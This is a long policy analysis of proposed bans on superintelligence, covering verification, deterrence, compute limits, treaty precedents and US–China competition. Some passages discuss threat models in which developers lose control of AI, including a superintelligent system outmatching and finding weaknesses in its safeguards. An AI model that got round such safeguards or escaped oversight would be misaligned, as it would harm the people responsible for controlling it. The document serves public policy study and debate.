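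Success is harder to interpret. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, treats "scaling" as a separate part of the problem. It concerns how confident developers want to be that methods that work now would also work on more capable systems. A model that cannot seize power may behave well because it has no chance of succeeding, or because it does not realise it could try. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what a system with a real chance would do.

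Theoretical work does not require anyone to build a dangerous system. Tegmark used a calculation to estimate how often one control method would fail, and he invited people with better ideas to publish them so that others could look for mistakes. Mathematicians can also prove that a program will never take certain actions, whatever input it receives. But such a proof covers only the actions they listed and the world as they described it. Even a correct proof gives no protection against harms that nobody thought to include.

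Developers could bring this evidence together in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that engineers use to show that reactors and railways are safe. It starts with a claim, such as "this system will not escape our control", and divides it into smaller claims that reviewers can check against evidence. A developer might argue that an AI system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from causing one, or that it would not try.

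Two of these arguments would be difficult to make for a system that met the statement's definition of superintelligence. It would be better than any human at hacking, planning and persuasion, so its developer could hardly argue that it was unable to cause harm. It would also be better at finding weaknesses in safeguards than the people who designed them. The developer would therefore have to rely heavily on evidence that the system would not try to cause harm, and weaker models provide that kind of evidence least reliably.

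Better methods for inspecting a model's internal workings might eventually supply that evidence. Without it, scientists could agree that the remaining risk was small, but they would be extrapolating from systems they had tested to one they had not. If there were no ban, a company building superintelligence would have to make the same extrapolation, but it wouldn't need anyone outside the company to agree before going ahead.

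## Whether an unverifiable ban helps or backfires

The conditions for lifting a ban matter only if developers obey it in the meantime, and critics doubt that anyone could tell whether they did. Their weaker objection is that a ban without verification would do nothing, because anyone determined to build superintelligence would carry on. The stronger one is that it would do harm, because honest developers would stop while dishonest ones continued in secret, and outsiders would lose sight of work that companies now describe in public reports and sometimes open to evaluators such as METR.

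Mindplex's accelerationist essay *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) argues that a ban would backfire because "if ASI [artificial superintelligence] is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it". It predicts that research would move to less regulated countries, that North Korea or Iran might pursue ASI covertly, and that criminals might work from leaked code in underground laboratories.

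The strong form of the objection assumes that some developers would be willing to break the law, that they could finish before anyone caught them, and that they would be more dangerous than whoever would have won an open race. Critics rarely defend the third assumption. If nobody can control a superintelligence, as many supporters of a ban believe, one built by criminals is no worse than one built by a famous company, and the ban's value depends on whether it delays superintelligence. Who builds it matters much more if the system would do what its owner wants.

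### When cheating pays

Suppose a developer gains *B* if it cheats without being caught. If inspectors catch it, which happens with probability *p*, it gains nothing and suffers a penalty *F*. The expected return from cheating is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pF*, which is negative when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *F*). If *B* is 10 and *F* is 5, the chance of detection must exceed 10/15, or two thirds, to make the expected return negative.

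A controllable superintelligence might give its owner a lasting military and economic lead, so *B* could be enormous. With the same penalty, the required chance of detection rises to 95% if *B* is 100 and to 99.5% if *B* is 1,000, and no inspectorate could promise detection rates that high. Governments could raise the penalty instead, but at *B* = 1,000 it would have to be 500 to bring the required chance of detection back to two thirds. A life sentence may be that severe for an executive. For a state, the equivalent might be a military attack on its data centres, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that leaders may be unwilling to commit to one.

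The formula assumes that detection comes before completion. If inspectors find the project only after it has succeeded, the cheater keeps the prize and the return is *B* − *pF*, which is positive whenever *B* is greater than *F*, even if detection is certain. Short projects are therefore harder to deter. To have a two-thirds chance of catching a year-long project before it finishes, inspectors need about a 9% chance of finding it each month, compared with about 31% for a three-month project.

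The size of *B* also depends on what the cheater believes. A government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would see little gain in building one, and might need little deterrence. Barnett adds that leaders worried enough to halt their own AI would probably be worried enough to punish violations elsewhere. Deterrence is weakest against people who think the warnings are exaggerated, and they are also the most likely to cheat.

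Verification also has to reassure governments that would rather comply. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too. Without that confidence, even a government that prefers to comply may start a secret project because it suspects its rival has one. Wagman thinks a pact could work without trust if it had agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also see verification as a way to widen cooperation between the two countries, within limits.

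### A treaty without inspectors and a treaty with them

The main precedent for an unverified ban is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The treaty bans its members from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it did not set up an inspection system. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

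The Soviet leadership expanded its weapons programme after signing. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines and secretly developed weapons. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but Western experts disagreed for years. The West did not learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

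This history is strong evidence for the weak form of the objection, since a determined state broke an unverified ban for almost two decades. It gives less support to the claim that such a ban does harm. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, and the Soviet programme was older still, so the convention was not why the United States gave up its weapons or why the Soviet Union started its programme. But the secrecy did harm people, because Soviet officials concealed the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak from the public. The people running a hidden AI project would have the same reason to conceal an accident.

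A secret AI project should be easier to find than a secret germ weapons programme, but missing one might be more dangerous. A weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant, while training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. The United States could tolerate a Soviet lead in biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons to deter their use, but it might have nothing comparable to deter the owner of a superintelligence.

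The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, took the opposite approach to verification. In the 1991 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear forces to 6,000 warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules. They exchanged data on their missiles, inspected each other's bases at short notice and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. American inspectors also kept a permanent watch outside a Russian missile factory. Both sides met the limits by the 2001 deadline. Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that governments will accept invasive monitoring despite deep distrust.

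The START treaties are weaker evidence that monitoring AI would work as well. A missile is large and has one purpose, whereas a data centre can serve chatbot users one day and carry out a prohibited training run the next. START could also tolerate some cheating. With thousands of warheads on each side, a dozen hidden missiles would have changed little, but a single hidden superintelligence could be decisive.

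Governments can also limit a ban to what they are able to check. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, in which the Americans wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but left underground tests legal. The equivalent for AI would be to prohibit the largest training runs first.

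### Draft treaties built on chips

Most detailed plans for verifying an AI ban rely on chips, because frontier developers need thousands of them and very few companies can make them. In a 2026 conference paper, Scher and colleagues present their draft treaty as one way the prohibition in the 2025 statement could work in practice. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored building. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing capacity, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

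*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international agreements, four of which set limits on training. Those four are the draft by Scher and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by ControlAI's Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

| Plan | Training forbidden above | Licence or monitoring required above |
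|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Not specified |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The strictest limit, 10^24 operations, is a thousandth of the loosest, 10^27. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 operations by 2025, so the loosest limit would have left the industry some room to grow. The strictest would forbid even a repeat of the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about four times as many operations as that limit allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need.

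Any of these limits requires inspectors to track new chips, monitor known chips and find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

### What each method can see

A chip registry records who owns each chip and where it is. New chips are fairly easy to follow because the supply chain is narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Officials could begin tracking each chip from the factory to the data centre without inventing much.

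Chips that were smuggled or sold before the registry existed are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Those are probably scattered among many small owners, but nobody can yet rule out that some are together in one place.

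Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips, install tamper-evident cameras and compare the work a company declares with what its machines do. They can also rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest visiting data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do at plants. They also suggest looking for implausible declarations, such as an AI company's claim that it spent $1 billion of computation on weather simulations.

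Inspectors can't visit a site they don't know about, and a government may refuse to let them into a military one. Counting chips and installing cameras requires no new technology. It is harder to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an old one without exposing the owner's secrets. If all else failed, inspectors could confirm that the machines were switched off, but switching them off would end lawful uses too.

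In Britain, ControlAI's draft bill would let inspectors enter business premises if the Home Secretary had reasonable grounds to suspect an offence. But obstructing an inspector, or ignoring an order to suspend work, would carry at most two years in prison, while developing superintelligence would carry up to life. A guilty executive would therefore be better off keeping inspectors out, unless prosecutors could prove the main offence some other way. Parliament could remove that incentive by raising the penalty for obstruction.

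Manufacturers could build chips that report their location, stop working without a current licence, or exchange data too slowly to be useful in a large cluster. Such chips would need fewer inspectors and could leave their owners free to do permitted work. But millions of existing chips lack these features, and owners of chips that have them can spend as long as they need looking for a way to disable them. On-chip mechanisms are also the least mature method. Barnett says that researchers have prototypes and demonstrations, but that a treaty would need devices that could withstand attack by a state. Sensors on power and network cables might cover older chips, but it is unclear whether they could do so in every case.

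A data centre with the capacity of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and gives off most of it as heat. It could fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, which is small for one with an array of cooling towers beside it. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searched satellite images for data centres and found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts, but missed all four below that. A 1-megawatt data centre can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt one fits in a shipping container.

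Electricity records become less informative in the same way. Data centres use power steadily day and night, unlike most offices, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, by one estimate that is probably too low, and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

Satellites can be used now, without permission from the country being observed, but they work best on sites whose owners aren't hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined state might be able to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult. Their detection limit is based on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

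A site just below the satellite limit could still far exceed the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, which is why they would monitor almost every cluster. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its nominal peak for this kind of work, 10,000 of them would complete 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, or 30 times the ceiling. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the ceiling.

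A cheat could also split one training run across many small sites. Baker and colleagues describe decentralised training as a growing problem for inspectors, and leading companies still publish research on doing it efficiently. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the unusual traffic this creates between sites, although a capable adversary might disguise it.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that satellites can't, such as a project's purpose and how close it is to success. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and ready in less than a year. They propose guaranteeing asylum and setting up reporting channels that would work under intense state surveillance. ControlAI's draft would require anonymous channels, immunity for people who report in good faith, and criminal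 penalties for anyone who retaliates. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could pay informants, but acknowledge that this might look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a secret project where people can talk freely. If 200 people know about a project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If fear reduces each person's chance to one in 10,000, the chance that anyone reports it falls to 2%. The Soviet case is closer to the second, since tens of thousands of people worked in the biological weapons programme for years before Vladimir Pasechnik described it to the West. An American company would find secrets harder to keep, but it would need to tell fewer people as AI took over more of its research.

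Inspectors could regularly interview the people capable of advancing frontier AI, of whom Scher and colleagues think there are only thousands or tens of thousands. If a government recruited many of them for a secret project, their absence elsewhere would be noticeable. Scher and Thiergart recommend holding the interviews in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety, and think a programme could be ready within a year. Their estimate concerns only the technique, and governments would still have to let their scientists attend. Interviews would also miss unlisted researchers, and coached witnesses could lie.

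The draft treaty also gives inspectors an indirect way to detect forbidden research. They would let medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign that somebody had been doing such research.

Several weak detection methods can be strong in combination. If satellites, sales records and informants each independently had a 30% chance of exposing a project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 66%. That is almost enough to deter the cheat for whom *B* is 10 and *F* is 5. With *B* at 1,000, deterrence would take 15 such methods. A state that planned carefully would try to defeat all of them together, so the real chance of detection would be lower.

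### A fixed limit weakens every year

Improving training efficiency is the most serious technical problem for any ban that relies on compute. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute limit permits more capable systems, and a hidden project can succeed with fewer chips.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a twofold to sixfold improvement each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* derives a much higher figure from the cheapest models to reach each level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

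Suppose that the first dangerous system would take 10^27 operations with today's methods, and that efficiency improves tenfold each year.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 320,000 |
| 1 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 10^24 | 320 |

At first, the developer would need about $10 billion worth of chips at 2025 prices, which it could hardly hide. After a year and a half, the project would fit into a site of 10,000 chips, close to the smallest that satellites reliably find. After three years, the training run would fall within even the strictest ceiling in the draft treaties. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) also reports that each dollar buys 49% more chip performance every year, so the hardware would by then cost about $3 million. Mindplex's underground laboratories are implausible today, but a well-funded criminal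 group could then build one.

The dates depend heavily on how fast efficiency improves. If it doubled each year, the project would shrink to 10,000 chips in five years and to the treaty ceiling in ten. If it rose 50-fold each year, those times would be 11 months and 21 months.

Regulators could lower the limit each year, but not indefinitely. Scher and colleagues point out that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. They would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification. They are "not excited about" this step, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. It would also become much less effective if AI could do the research, because officials can interview scientists but would have to find the chips running an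 automated researcher.

A ban might itself slow the erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers evidence that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. A developer confined to small runs would benefit less from them. Epoch AI finds this plausible but cautions that the paper's experiments used no more than 10^18 operations, and that its conclusion extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger.

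Epoch AI also thinks that much of the progress comes from better data, including text generated by stronger models to train weaker ones. An early example of this technique kept 97% of the original model's abilities while using 3% of the computation. The technique helps people catch up with existing systems, but they couldn't use it to copy a superintelligence that hadn't been built. The highest estimates measure this kind of catching up, so they probably overstate how fast a secret project could advance beyond the frontier. However, if AI has begun to speed up AI research, estimates based on past years may be too low.

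Verification becomes far harder once someone has trained a dangerous model. Barnett notes that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but can then run it on a few. The leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Officials supervising the destruction of a superintelligence under the US bill could confirm only that the copies they found were destroyed.

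### What an imperfect ban would still stop

Supporters can concede all of this and still reply that having to work in secret would hinder developers. A company that wants to build superintelligence today can raise billions from investors, advertise for staff and apply for planning permission for a data centre. If the work were illegal, banks and shareholders would become accomplices by funding it, and few would agree to do so.

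The largest training sites would also be very hard to hide. According to Epoch AI, the biggest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and a site that uses a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. If a ban limited a secret project to 15,000 H100s, the project would have a hundredth of that computing capacity. It would make up the difference in two years if efficiency improved tenfold each year, or in about four years if it improved threefold. The delay would be longer if the team could no longer learn from rivals' published work, and shorter if it started from a stolen leading model. An unverified ban could therefore delay a secret project by some years, though not by the decades that some supporters want.

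This reply is most convincing when applied to companies and criminals. A government can fund a secret project from its defence budget, draft scientists and put the chips on a military base. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, so a slow, public negotiation could create the hidden capacity that inspectors would later have to find. The British draft would not cover a foreign government's secret project, because it exempts work done wholly outside the United Kingdom.

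Whether a ban would hide the work from outsiders depends on the measures that accompany it. A law that copied the 2025 statement word for word would give companies a reason to stop publishing and give no one the power to inspect their work. Both bills would probably leave governments better informed than they are now, because the US bill includes a monitoring department and ControlAI's draft includes compute registers. Companies can already keep their most advanced models to themselves, so a ban would reduce openness less than the objection implies. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier AI development can be constrained in ways that auditors can verify. This is plausible for large companies with known sites, where nearly all frontier work now happens.

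A ban could also come before the means of checking it. After the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, scientists became much better at detecting underground explosions, and in 1996 governments agreed on a complete ban with a worldwide network of sensors, although that treaty has not taken effect. But verification may not follow a ban, even after decades. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature more than 50 years ago and still has no inspectorate.

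Scher and colleagues propose reaching a full ban in stages, starting with measures to share information and build confidence. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for the whole agreement. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, imagines the two countries combining these tools only after a "warning shot", an AI incident bad enough to alarm them both. By then, efficiency gains might have made dangerous systems possible at small sites.

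Governments could prepare for a ban now without prohibiting anything. Barnett recommends that they record where existing chips are, require new ones to report their location, and steer small customers towards renting computing power instead of buying chips. These steps would have little downside if superintelligence turned out to be distant or safe. They would also make a later ban more likely to work, because inspectors may have to search for any chip that leaves the factory untracked.

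## Whether a ban would hand the lead to China

Even if the United States enforced a ban perfectly, with an inspector in every American data centre, it would not bind anyone in China. Daniel Castro raised this objection when Sanders and Casar announced their bill. In a statement from ITIF, he said the bill would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage", because China would not stop developing advanced AI "simply because the United States does". The full argument has four premises:

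1. Under a ban, the United States would stop working towards superintelligence.
2. China would carry on.
3. China would then build superintelligence before anyone else.
4. That would be worse than the United States building it first.

Castro warned that China would pull decisively ahead in a technology he expects to matter more than any other for decades. He argued that this would damage American competitiveness and national security and do nothing to remove the underlying risks.

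Others in Washington defend parts of the argument without mentioning the bill. Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins implies that it matters greatly which country reaches it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accuse Beijing of "using stolen intelligence to close the gap". Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, wants more diplomacy with China than they do, but in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) he also recalls working to keep the American lead so that AI would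 "work for us rather than against us".

The argument applies less well to Britain. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent could move the work to California, so a British ban would probably shift research to the United States before it helped China.

### Two versions of the race

The strength of the argument depends on what a superintelligence would do for the country that built it. Suppose each country either bans superintelligence or builds it. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

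| If the winner controls the system | China bans | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US bans** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US builds** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A country that builds superintelligence alone gains a lasting advantage over the other. If both build it, each has some chance of winning, but the race harms both. Whatever the other country does, building gives the higher payoff, 5 instead of 3 if the other bans development and 2 instead of 0 if the other builds. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would prefer two bans to a race, but each would gain by breaking a promise to stop, so they need inspections and penalties to enforce it.

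| If nobody controls the system | China bans | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US bans** | 3, 3 | −10, −9 |
| **US builds** | −9, −10 | −9, −9 |

In this case, a superintelligence is a disaster for everyone. A country that builds one does slightly better than a country that doesn't, only because it profits from its AI for a while before the disaster. The United States therefore does far better by banning if China bans, but slightly better by building if China builds. A mutual ban is stable if each country trusts the other to keep it, but a race is also stable if each expects the other to build.

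If nobody can control the system, the United States needs only a little trust in China for a ban to be the better choice. If it thinks China will ban with probability *q*, banning is worth 13*q* − 10 on average and building is worth −9, so banning is better whenever *q* is above about 8%. If the winner keeps control, building is worth 2 points more than banning, whatever *q* is.

Nobody knows which case is real. Let *c* be the chance that a builder controls its system. A country that is sure the other will ban then expects 5*c* − 9(1 − *c*) from building alone, which is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint as long as *c* is below about 86%. If the prize for winning is 50 instead of 5, that threshold falls to about 20%. Much of the dispute about China is therefore a dispute about how likely a builder is to keep control. Tegmark puts the chance of losing control without regulation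 at over 90%, so he should prefer mutual restraint even with the larger prize. Ball thinks an AI takeover very unlikely, and on his estimate building is the better choice with either prize.

### A ban on one country and a ban on both

If China is certain to build, a unilateral American ban scores worse in both tables. But when nobody can control the system, the difference is only one point, and the table leaves out the value of delay. Suppose American companies would need 24 months to build a superintelligence and China is seven months behind. If the Americans stopped and China kept up the American pace, China would get there in 31 months. If China progressed at only half that pace after passing the last American models, it would need 55 months. The ban would therefore delay superintelligence by 7 to 31 months. Someone who expects to lose control of the system would value that delay, while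 someone who expects the winner to keep control would object that it gives China time to win.

Castro's objection is therefore strongest against the US bill, which would stop American companies first and direct the government to seek international agreements. It does not apply to an agreement under which China stops too. A critic of such an agreement has to argue that China would refuse to sign it or would cheat, and whether anyone could detect cheating is a separate problem.

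Some American officials object to an agreement too. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in September that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Critics who say that China will never stop have a weaker argument if they also oppose asking China to stop.

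Congress could avoid most of the risk of acting alone by making an American ban depend on a Chinese one. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. The partial test-ban treaty followed within two months. In an earlier informal pause, the nuclear powers of the day stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a series that included the largest bomb ever exploded. The United States was testing again within about two weeks. Restarting an AI industry whose staff had found other jobs would take much longer, so a reciprocal ban would need to keep American companies able to resume until China was bound.

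### How far behind China is

The prediction that China would build superintelligence first is plausible only if China is close. Several organisations measure how long Chinese models take to match American ones. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, runs its own tests, including those in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Others compare the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and which mostly come from China. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's figures for hacking ability, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives a later estimate.

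| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, overall ability, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, overall ability, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall ability, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking, June 2026 | About 4 months |
| Clark | Two Chinese open models, hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
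| Mantell and Stewart | Best open model, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Test scores can give very different impressions of the gap between American and Chinese models. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best models from each country at 2.7%, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of around 3% the lowest on record. But by 8 December no Chinese model was in the top ten of the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been 4 points.

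The choice of test explains much of this disagreement. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 93%. On CAISI's own private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. A test cannot show which model is much better when every leading model gets nearly full marks, and developers may have trained on public questions. Artificial Analysis now gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks, which explains part of the widening of the gap since January, but apparently not all of it. Huxiu reports that the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

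The House committees are more worried. They say the assumption that China is safely six months behind "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. They cite a September report by an American developer that the newest model from Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is not much shorter than six, but the committees have reason to worry about a lag of any length when the Chinese model is free to download.

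Other tests found a clearer American lead in the same field. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot on a simulated attack against a corporate network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

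The lead is therefore several months, and it has probably grown since the summer. These comparisons also exclude better models that American companies have not released. If American work stopped tomorrow, Chinese developers could probably match today's public models within about a year. They would then have to make the remaining advances themselves.

### Chips and copied models

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. AsiaOne reports that the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence is the H200, which is in the company's second tier. In mid-November the Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including for chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, which were "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying that the controls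 work, but according to one estimate in Huxiu, a leading American developer has more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek.

Some chips reach China despite the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, equivalent to nearly 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices. The newsletter also cites research that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption in the chip supply chain. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators expect the pressure to help China in the end, because more curbs will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

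A unilateral ban would make the export controls more important. If American companies could no longer train frontier models, chipmakers would lose some of their biggest customers and would lobby to sell to China. Congress could keep the controls in place, so that China would have to build superintelligence with a small share of the world's best chips. China would catch up much sooner if Congress let the controls lapse.

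Chinese companies also learn from American models through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and networks of proxies to collect these outputs. It concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted this way. Huxiu lists American efforts to block distillation among the reasons Chinese developers are struggling. But distillation has limits, because a student model can learn to imitate answers without gaining all the skill that produced them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weakness at the hardest attacks.

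If the committee is right about distillation, the argument that China would reach superintelligence first becomes weaker, because after an American halt Chinese developers would have no stronger models to learn from once they had caught up. American officials who credit more of China's progress to theft therefore have less reason to expect China to reach superintelligence alone. A halt would still let China close the remaining gap, and Chinese laboratories also do original research, so they might then move ahead slowly instead of stopping.

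### Whether China is trying to build it

Some Chinese companies openly aim at superintelligence. At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu said that human-level AI was only a starting point and that the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) describes an NBC News article which found that the announcement challenged the common belief that China cares about practical uses of AI while Americans pursue the frontier.

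The government's plans fit that belief better. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to have more than 70% of the country using AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but it sets no date for superintelligence. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, China promoted AI for industry and for poorer countries, according to the introduction to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). That article translates a report in which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese AI was 3 to 12 months behind but catching up quickly.

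A state can help companies build superintelligence without having a plan for it. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's leading developers make heavy losses and survive on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, which would suggest it sees them as strategic assets. Alibaba's ambition makes it likely that somebody in China would keep trying to build superintelligence after an American ban. It is much less certain that the government would provide enough chips and electricity for that effort to succeed.

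The words officials use no longer reliably show what either country is aiming for. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to call AI "super intelligence" because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). A Chinese or American official who uses the term may therefore be referring to any AI, including an ordinary chatbot.

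### What Chinese leaders and scientists have said

The best evidence that China might agree to stop is that Chinese officials have repeatedly warned about losing control of AI. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for a global framework reached by consensus. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects these and similar remarks. MIRI wants an international halt and chose the most encouraging statements, but many of them come from very senior officials.

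Prominent Chinese scientists go further. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the 2025 statement. Yao won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and is one of the leaders of China's AI safety institute. Zhang is a former president of the internet company Baidu. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said at a panel with Sanders in April 2026 that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe.

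Zeng had already put his case to a large Chinese audience. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed parts of his interview with a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. The editor's note introduced it by citing the open letter's call for a temporary prohibition. Zeng argued that "it is better to slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster, that countries with advanced AI bore a greater responsibility, and that the world needed an effective international institution. He does not endorse a ban in the excerpts, and China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own. Still, a state-owned newspaper printed an argument for slowing down, so the idea is evidently not taboo.

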